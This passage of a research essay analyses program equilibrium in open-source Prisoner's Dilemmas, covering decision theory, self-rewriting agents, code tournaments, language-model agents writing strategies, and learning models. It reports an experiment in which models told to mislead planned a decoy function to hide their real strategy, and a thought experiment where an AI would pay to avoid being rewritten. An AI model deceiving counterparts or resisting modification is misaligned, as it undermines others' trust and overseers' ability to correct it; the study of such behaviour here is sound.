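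The causal decision theorist can answer with a principle that Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The principle forbids choosing an option when you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. If both designers submit CooperateBot, each knows that DefectBot would have earned her 5. If both submit DefectBot, neither would have gained by submitting CooperateBot, which would have earned her 0.

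But the principle rules out cooperation only if we hold the other designer's program fixed when calculating what the alternative would have earned, and Drescher rejects that assumption. If both designers are certain to run the same deterministic procedure, the payoff of 5 also comes from an outcome their procedure can't produce. The causal answer is more plausible when the designers only resemble each other, since one could then defect while the other cooperates. Drescher says the perfect symmetry in his argument may be rare, and that he knows of no fully satisfactory treatment of less rational players.

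That caution applies to Hofstadter's friends. At least three of the six cooperators had reasons unrelated to his argument. One flipped a coin, one didn't want a journal to record him as a defector, and one said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting.

Hofstadter also considers players who cooperate with some probability p. If two players use the same p but make separate random draws, each averages

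1 + 3p − p²,

which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. At p = ½, the players make the same move only half the time, well below 5/7, yet both would gain if their shared procedure used a higher p. The frequency with which their moves match is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a procedure.

Someone who supplies both designers with their procedure has an easier question. Suppose a firm sells both the same procedure and wants its customers to do well. A procedure that submits CooperateBot earns each customer 3, and one that submits DefectBot earns each customer 1. Choosing between them is an ordinary choice as long as nothing else depends on how the firm makes it. The output question about the designers has been replaced by a program question about their supplier. But designers can also be alike without a common supplier, as Hofstadter hoped his friends would be, and then nobody chooses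 the procedure for both.

### Adding FairBot to the menu

If the designers can also submit FairBot, cooperation is stable even when their choices are completely independent, because two FairBots are an equilibrium, as explained earlier. With only CooperateBot and DefectBot available, cooperation required a correlation above 5/7.

Correlation could still determine which equilibrium the designers reach, since two DefectBots are also an equilibrium. A designer who is certain that the other will submit DefectBot gets 1 with either DefectBot or FairBot, so she has no reason to prefer FairBot. If she instead expects the other designer to make the same choice between these two programs as she does with probability r, her expected payoff is 1 + 2r with FairBot and 1 with DefectBot. FairBot is then better for any r above zero. But any chance that the other designer submits FairBot for reasons unrelated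 to her choice would also make FairBot better.

Correlation between the designers' choices matters more if the other designer might submit CooperateBot. A designer who holds the other's program fixed prefers DefectBot to FairBot whenever she thinks CooperateBot is the more likely opponent. A designer who is sure that the other will choose as she does expects 1 if she submits DefectBot and 3 if she submits FairBot, so she prefers FairBot.

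Being alike also helps designers who want to submit CliqueBot but have to agree on its exact text. If they run the same deterministic procedure on the same input, they submit the same text and get 3 each. Causal reasoners can benefit too, because each only has to predict which version the other will submit and then submit the same one, without considering what would follow if their shared procedure returned something else.

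Similar players can also end up in the worse equilibrium. Hofstadter describes a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If each of the other nineteen players pushes with probability e, independently, refraining earns on average

$1,000 × (1 − e)¹⁹,

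which is more than $100 only while e is below about 11%. Hofstadter worries about what he calls "reverberant doubt". A player who feels a slight temptation to push realises that the others probably feel it too. That makes pushing more attractive, and the others realise this as well, until everyone pushes. FairBot protects its designer from this kind of doubt in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other designer submits DefectBot after all, FairBot still earns 1, the most that any program can earn against it.

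Designers who can predict each other may also compete over unequal equilibria. Suppose the first designer is known to insist on the deal that gives her 4 and the other designer 1.5 on average, with a program that punishes anything else. Refusing would leave the second designer with at most 1, so she does best to accept, and the first designer gains by being predictable. But if each designer insists on the deal that favours her, both get 1. Demski describes this competition in *Logical Time*, which treats some logical facts as coming earlier than others. Agents who try to predict each other compete to be later in this order, but he notes that in games like chicken it can be better to be earlier.

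### Rewriting before or after the copy

An agent that can rewrite its own code is a designer whose program is its future self. Soares and Fallenstein use such an agent to show that, for someone who reasons causally, the best program depends on when other people obtained the code. Their example has four steps:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The original and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
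4. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, a causal reasoner sees that the copy will inherit any change. Rewriting itself to cooperate will earn it 3 and staying a defector will earn it 1, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that opportunity, then at step 3 it treats the other's decision as independent of its own. Becoming a cooperator would then lower its payoff whatever the other does, so both stay defectors and get 1 each.

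The agent wants the same thing at both times, but by step 3 it can no longer causally affect what the other does. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences alone don't determine its best action. We also need a method for working out what each possible action would lead to.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) would write for itself. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor creates also treat the moment when the original agent wrote the successor's code as special.

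In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agent does well or badly depending on which code the opponent used:

| Opponent | What a causal reasoner writes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, which reads the new code | A program that cooperates | 3 |
| A copy made after the rewrite | A program that cooperates | 3 |
| A copy made before the rewrite | A program that defects | 1 |
| An opponent who correctly predicted the new program from the old code | A program that defects | 1 |

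In the last row, the opponent predicts what the new program will do, then submits CooperateBot if it expects cooperation and DefectBot if it expects defection. If the predictions are only sometimes right, their accuracy replaces r. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict their own AI system with 90% accuracy. An agent that takes this correlation into account expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates, while a causal reasoner still defects.

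Drescher goes further and would have the agent cooperate even after seeing the opponent's program. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and you can see the million dollars. The predictor put it there only because her simulation showed that you would take that box alone on seeing it. Drescher says you should still leave the thousand behind, because if you took both boxes, the million wouldn't be there. By the same reasoning, a designer who sees that the predictor has submitted CooperateBot should submit a program that cooperates with it, even though DefectBot would earn 5 against CooperateBot. Drescher admits that he can't fully defend this in a short talk.

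Others can exploit an agent that ignores predictions based on its old code. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. If the original code would lead the AI to rewrite itself to refuse, he could work this out and would not release the virus.

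A causal reasoner doesn't make the change, because the researcher's prediction is about the old code and nothing the AI does now can change that prediction. If the AI expects the blackmail to happen anyway, being able to pay saves it $50 million, so it might spend up to $49 million to avoid being changed. Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't solve this if the agent still judges policies by their causal effects.

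The AI's programmer could have solved the problem by writing different code in the first place. She would have compared an AI that pays with one that refuses. The researcher would have read whichever one she wrote, so this was an ordinary choice for her, unless the researcher had predicted her choice too.

### One program for two games

A program's behaviour in one game can also affect what happens in another, even if only one of them takes place. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each write a program and then someone flips a fair coin.

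If the coin lands heads, the programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each can pay $100 to give the other $200, so mutual cooperation earns each of them $100, while a lone defector gains $200 and the cooperator loses $100. If it lands tails, the programs can read each other's code. One proposes how to split $1,000, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

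Taken alone, the game on heads gives Bob no reason to cooperate. But on tails, Alice's program reads Bob's code and works out what it would have done on heads. If it would have cooperated, Alice's program settles for $500. Otherwise it insists on $700. If Alice's program cooperates on heads and Bob's accepts her terms on tails, Bob's average payoffs are:

- if his program cooperates on heads: ½ × $100 + ½ × $500 = $300
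- if his program defects on heads: ½ × $200 + ½ × $300 = $250

Bob therefore writes a program that cooperates. Alice averages $300 in both cases, so the extra $200 exactly compensates her.

If the coin lands heads with probability p, then by defecting Bob gains $100 with probability p and loses at most his $500 share with probability 1 − p. Alice's threat can therefore deter him only if p is below 5/6, which is also the limit that StrivingForLegibility gives.

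Once the coin has landed on heads, Bob's running program can't cause anything on tails. It could justify cooperating only by computing how Alice's program would have treated it if its own output on heads were different. Bob doesn't need that reasoning, because he chooses one program for both cases before the flip and can compare $300 with $250.

This depends on Bob submitting a single program. Suppose he could wait for the coin flip and then write a program for whichever game came up. On tails, Alice's program would find nothing in his code about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would have to predict what Bob himself would have submitted on heads. If Bob reasons causally, on heads he would submit a program that defects. Alice's program can predict this, so on tails it insists on $700.

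## What happens when people, language models and learning algorithms choose programs

A designer who knows that her opponent is FairBot should submit a program that cooperates. Real designers rarely know their opponent, and many couldn't write FairBot or predict what it would do. Even so, people have entered programs in tournaments, language models have written them on request, and learning algorithms have adjusted them in small steps. Visible code led to cooperation in some of these cases, but in others the programs hardly used their opponent's code.

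### A single-round tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen invited readers of the discussion site LessWrong to submit programs for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with visible source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to return a move. Mutual defection earned each program 1 point, so a program would have scored 20 if all its games had ended that way. The top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time and the other two half the time.

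Luck strongly affected this result. Three people submitted versions of CooperateBot that behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the three CooperateBots averaged about 26 each, the winner fell to third place with 35.0, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

The program with the best average, 37.1, cooperated with CooperateBot. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that tested it by running it against CooperateBot would have seen it cooperate, but it would then have defected against that opponent. An opponent that ran it twice would have exceeded the time limit and scored 0. The second-best program averaged 36.2. Its designer expected many programs to simulate their opponents and meant it to cooperate with them, but in the original run it defected every time.

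Programs that checked the opponent's text did badly. The one that came last, both in the original run and on average, looked for particular words. It cooperated with the second-best program because that program's code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code didn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

Running the opponent's code had problems too. A program that chooses at random can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. A commenter thought the serious entrants had focused on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field.

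One of the people who submitted CooperateBot had read the discussion beforehand and seen more interest in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting the naive. This person guessed that other programs would cooperate with CooperateBot but fail to cooperate with each other. That was a sensible way to approach the program question, but the guess was wrong.

### A repeated tournament with 240 characters

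Isaac King later ran a similar contest on the prediction market site Manifold, described in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* Each entry was a line of JavaScript. Programs received the opponent's code, its ID number and the history of the match, which lasted between 1 and 100 games. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. A program's score was the sum of its average points per game against all 42 valid entries, including itself. King received 62 submissions and disqualified 20, mostly for errors or for modifying shared variables.

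If everyone had cooperated, each program would have scored 84. Only the winner did better.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner, which simulates the opponent | 85.5 |
| Runner-up, with responses written for particular opponents | 80.0 |
| Two programs that cooperate until the opponent defects once | 68.3 and 68.7 |
| Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move | 66.2 |
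| DefectBot | 57.0 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's code contains "r = 1" | 55.0 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's code is longer than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| Cooperates with itself and with code that doesn't contain "Math" | 48.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 |

The winner ran the opponent's code to find the opponent's current move, then its next two moves if the winner defected twice in a row. If the opponent cooperated and then defected twice in these runs, the winner played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBot and cooperated with programs that would punish defection. Some entries tried to detect simulation by looking for traces of the function King had supplied for running code, so the winner built its own version.

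The three text checks in the table all did worse than DefectBot. The check for "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate in this contest, is unreliable because a program can contain it without cooperating. One entry began with "r = 1" and replaced the value in its next instruction.

Checking for particular opponents worked much better. Participants could submit up to three programs, and anyone who submitted three had to make at least two public. Others could therefore read most of the programs in advance and write a response to each ID number. Some entries cooperated only with chosen IDs, and four of them favoured the winner, though its designer hadn't arranged this. One participant had submitted three of the four after deciding that it was more profitable to pick a strong program, help it and bet on it. According to the winner's designer, the top five would have finished in the same order without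 such help.

The two contests aren't directly comparable. Tit-for-tat beat most of the other programs in the repeated game without reading any code, because earlier rounds showed whether the opponent cooperated. In the single-round game, code was the only evidence, and the programs with the best average results mostly defected.

### Language models as designers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models do the designers' job. They first tested whether models can predict what such programs do. They took 239 strategies from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs when their names and comments were removed, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

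In the main experiment, two agents running the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each pair of programs played ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new program, until they had written ten programs each. While running, a program could also read its current opponent's code. The agents had one of three instructions:

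- maximise your score,
- maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, or
- maximise your score, misleading the opponent where this helps.

The agents also wrote programs for the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every combination of instructions ten times in both games.

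All three types of agent generally earned most against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. These results are average payoffs, which don't measure how often the programs cooperated.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each new program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit the opponent most often, and only they wrote misleading code with any frequency. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent identified its opponent's fixed greedy rule and planned a program that would use the rule to predict the opponent's next step. It also planned to hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, but the finished program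 included only the prediction.

The programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The agents still responded to the opponent's code, but they did so when writing their next program. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's earlier code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat.

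The experiment is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than it first appears, because two tit-for-tat programs can cooperate in a repeated game without seeing any code. The agents also met ten times, so an agent could punish an opponent's last program by writing a harsher one. Neither tit-for-tat nor this kind of punishment is possible in a one-shot game between two programs that nobody will revise.

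In a smaller experiment, two agents running DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate if the opponent's code was similar to their own. Each pair of programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases.

These are high rates for programs with different texts. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that always fell back this way would cooperate in every round. One could find out how much the similarity checks contributed by running the same programs with the opponent's code hidden.

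Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked which type of agent would spread through a population. They used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

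They call these end points approximate program equilibria. That label seems too strong, because the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, not every program a designer could submit.

### Learning by small changes

Programs written as text are hard to improve gradually, because changing one character can change everything a program does or stop it from running. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study programs that consist of numbers, as neural networks do. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ, and both numbers are visible. The first player cooperates with probability

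p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and the second player's probability has the same form with the two numbers exchanged. σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither responds at all.

The players learn by gradient ascent. Each works out how a tiny change in her own θ would affect her payoff, then moves θ a small step in the direction that increases it. This is the program question, restricted to programs very close to her current one. She holds the opponent's θ fixed in the calculation, but the opponent's move can change because the opponent's program reads her new θ.

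Suppose both numbers start at 0, so both players cooperate half the time. With the payoffs used here, raising her own probability of cooperation by one percentage point costs a player 0.015 on average, while a rise of one point in the opponent's probability earns her 0.035. A small increase in θ₁ raises the opponent's probability by γ times as much as her own. She therefore gains if

γ > 0.015/0.035 = 3/7.

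Todorov and colleagues prove the general version of this threshold for symmetric games with two moves. The first steps of learning lead towards defection below the threshold and towards cooperation above it. In simulations of four games, the outcome of learning switched close to the predicted value.

The earlier calculation for designers who might be running the same procedure also gave a threshold of 3/7, assuming that unrelated designers cooperate half the time. In both cases, part of the opponent's behaviour changes along with the player's own. A causal decision theorist would reject the earlier calculation but accept this one, because here the opponent's program reads the number she changed.

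A player who tries only small changes can't tell whether a large one would raise her payoff. Suppose γ is 0.8, θ can be anything from −10 to 10, and both players have reached 10. They cooperate almost every time and average about 3 each. If one of them lowers her θ slightly, her payoff falls. If she jumps to −10, she cooperates only 12% of the time while her opponent still cooperates 88% of the time, so she averages about 4.3. Gradient ascent would leave her at 10, even though the pair is not an equilibrium.

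Todorov and colleagues therefore check for equilibrium separately, by fixing one player's number at the end of the range and calculating the other player's payoff for every number she could choose. Mutual cooperation passes this test in their main example of the Prisoner's Dilemma but fails it in another example with weaker coupling.

In another version, the players also learned how strongly to respond to each other, and a small neural network helped determine their moves. Here the threshold applies to the ratio of the weight on the opponent's number to the weight on the player's own. Learning reached high payoffs if this ratio started at 1.5. If both weights started at 0, learning didn't reliably find cooperation, even though the same network could represent it. Players that don't yet respond to each other have little to gain from changing their visible numbers.

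In the simple model, players cannot change their behaviour without changing the number their opponent sees. If a player could keep displaying 10 while changing how her program used it, she could defect every time against an opponent who went on cooperating.

### When programs see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues study when this kind of hidden change is possible. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief gives a probability for each program in a known list, and it depends on which program the opponent's designer submitted. The belief assigns probability 1 to that program under full information and is the same whatever the designer submitted under no information.

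A player has undetectable deviations if she can always switch to a program that makes any move she likes and looks the same to her opponent. If both players have them, the pure equilibria of the program game have exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If both programs cooperated, either designer could switch to one that looks the same but defects. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so the designer who switched would get 5 instead of 3.

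Partial information can be enough to prevent this. Suppose two programs each cooperate if the opponent looks cooperative, and a defecting program looks cooperative with probability q. A designer who switches to the defecting program averages 1 + 4q, by the same calculation as for DefectBot against a mix of CooperateBot and FairBot, so she gains only if her new program looks cooperative more than half the time.

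Duclaux and colleagues let eight programs play each other to see how much information programs need to cooperate. The eight included CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With full information, the game had equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and mutual defection, but replicator dynamics reached full cooperation from every starting population they sampled. DupocBot survived alone in some populations, but more often alongside CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat.

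They then reduced the information in two ways. In the first, the signal depended on how differently two programs behave against the others in the list. In the second, it depended on how different their code is. They measured information on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 identifies the opponent exactly. They also varied the programs' caution, which is the share of a program's belief that had to fall on opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperated.

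Cooperation appeared suddenly as information increased. With signals about behaviour and a required probability of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information. At a required probability of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was 0.14 with signals about behaviour and 0.07 with signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed full information.

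Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling. Some of these results assume one answer to the unsolved question of how long a proof that a search fails must be. Under the other answer, cooperation still appears when information is high, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Information about code worked well here because these programs faced only eight possible opponents, and even a rough measure of the code helped to identify which one they had met. The successful ID checks on Manifold also relied on a known list. Text checks did badly in the tournaments because the word checks had to handle whatever people chose to write.

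A program could also receive a single number that measures how similar its opponent is to itself. Duclaux and colleagues attribute this model to Oesterheld and co-authors (2023), whose programs use the number to choose a probability of cooperating. The model inspired the DeepSeek experiment described above. Unlike CliqueBot, a program that accepts near matches can cooperate despite a stray space or comment, but a designer might then submit a near match that defects. The calculation with q applies again, so accepting near matches is safe only if most defecting variants still look too different to be accepted.

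### The move that the program didn't make

These experiments all address the program question, because in each one the program changes and its new payoff can be calculated or observed. Tournament organisers compare different entries, Kimi-K2 writes a new program after each match, and gradient ascent compares nearby values of θ. None of the experiments measures what a deterministic program would have earned if the same code had returned a different move against the same opponent. Rerunning the program would not show this, because it would return the same move.

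With the random programs on LessWrong, the same code sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, so one could rerun a match many times and compare the average payoffs after each move. If the opponent's move doesn't depend on that random draw, defection will always have the higher average payoff, as it did for copies that explored at random. This result doesn't apply when both moves are the output of the same deterministic function.

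The Manifold winner comes closer to computing what would happen if it made a different move. It simulates how the opponent would respond to two defections, even when it is going to cooperate. It gives the simulated opponent a false history containing those defections, and shows it the text of tit-for-tat instead of the winner's own code. The simulation therefore changes what the opponent reads, without assuming that the winner's code returns a different output.

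A related question is whether language models treat a copy's move as tied to their own. The experiment with Kimi-K2 agents wasn't designed to test this, and the agents weren't told that they ran the same model. To test it, researchers could tell a model that it is playing a single round against a copy of itself, and compare its choices with those it makes against an unrelated opponent that it expects to cooperate equally often. The expectations need to match because a model might cooperate with a copy simply because it expects the copy to be kind and wants to be kind in return. If the model still cooperated more with the copy, that would suggest it was counting the copy's move as a consequence of its own choice, though the test couldn't settle the decision-theoretic question of whether it was right to do so.
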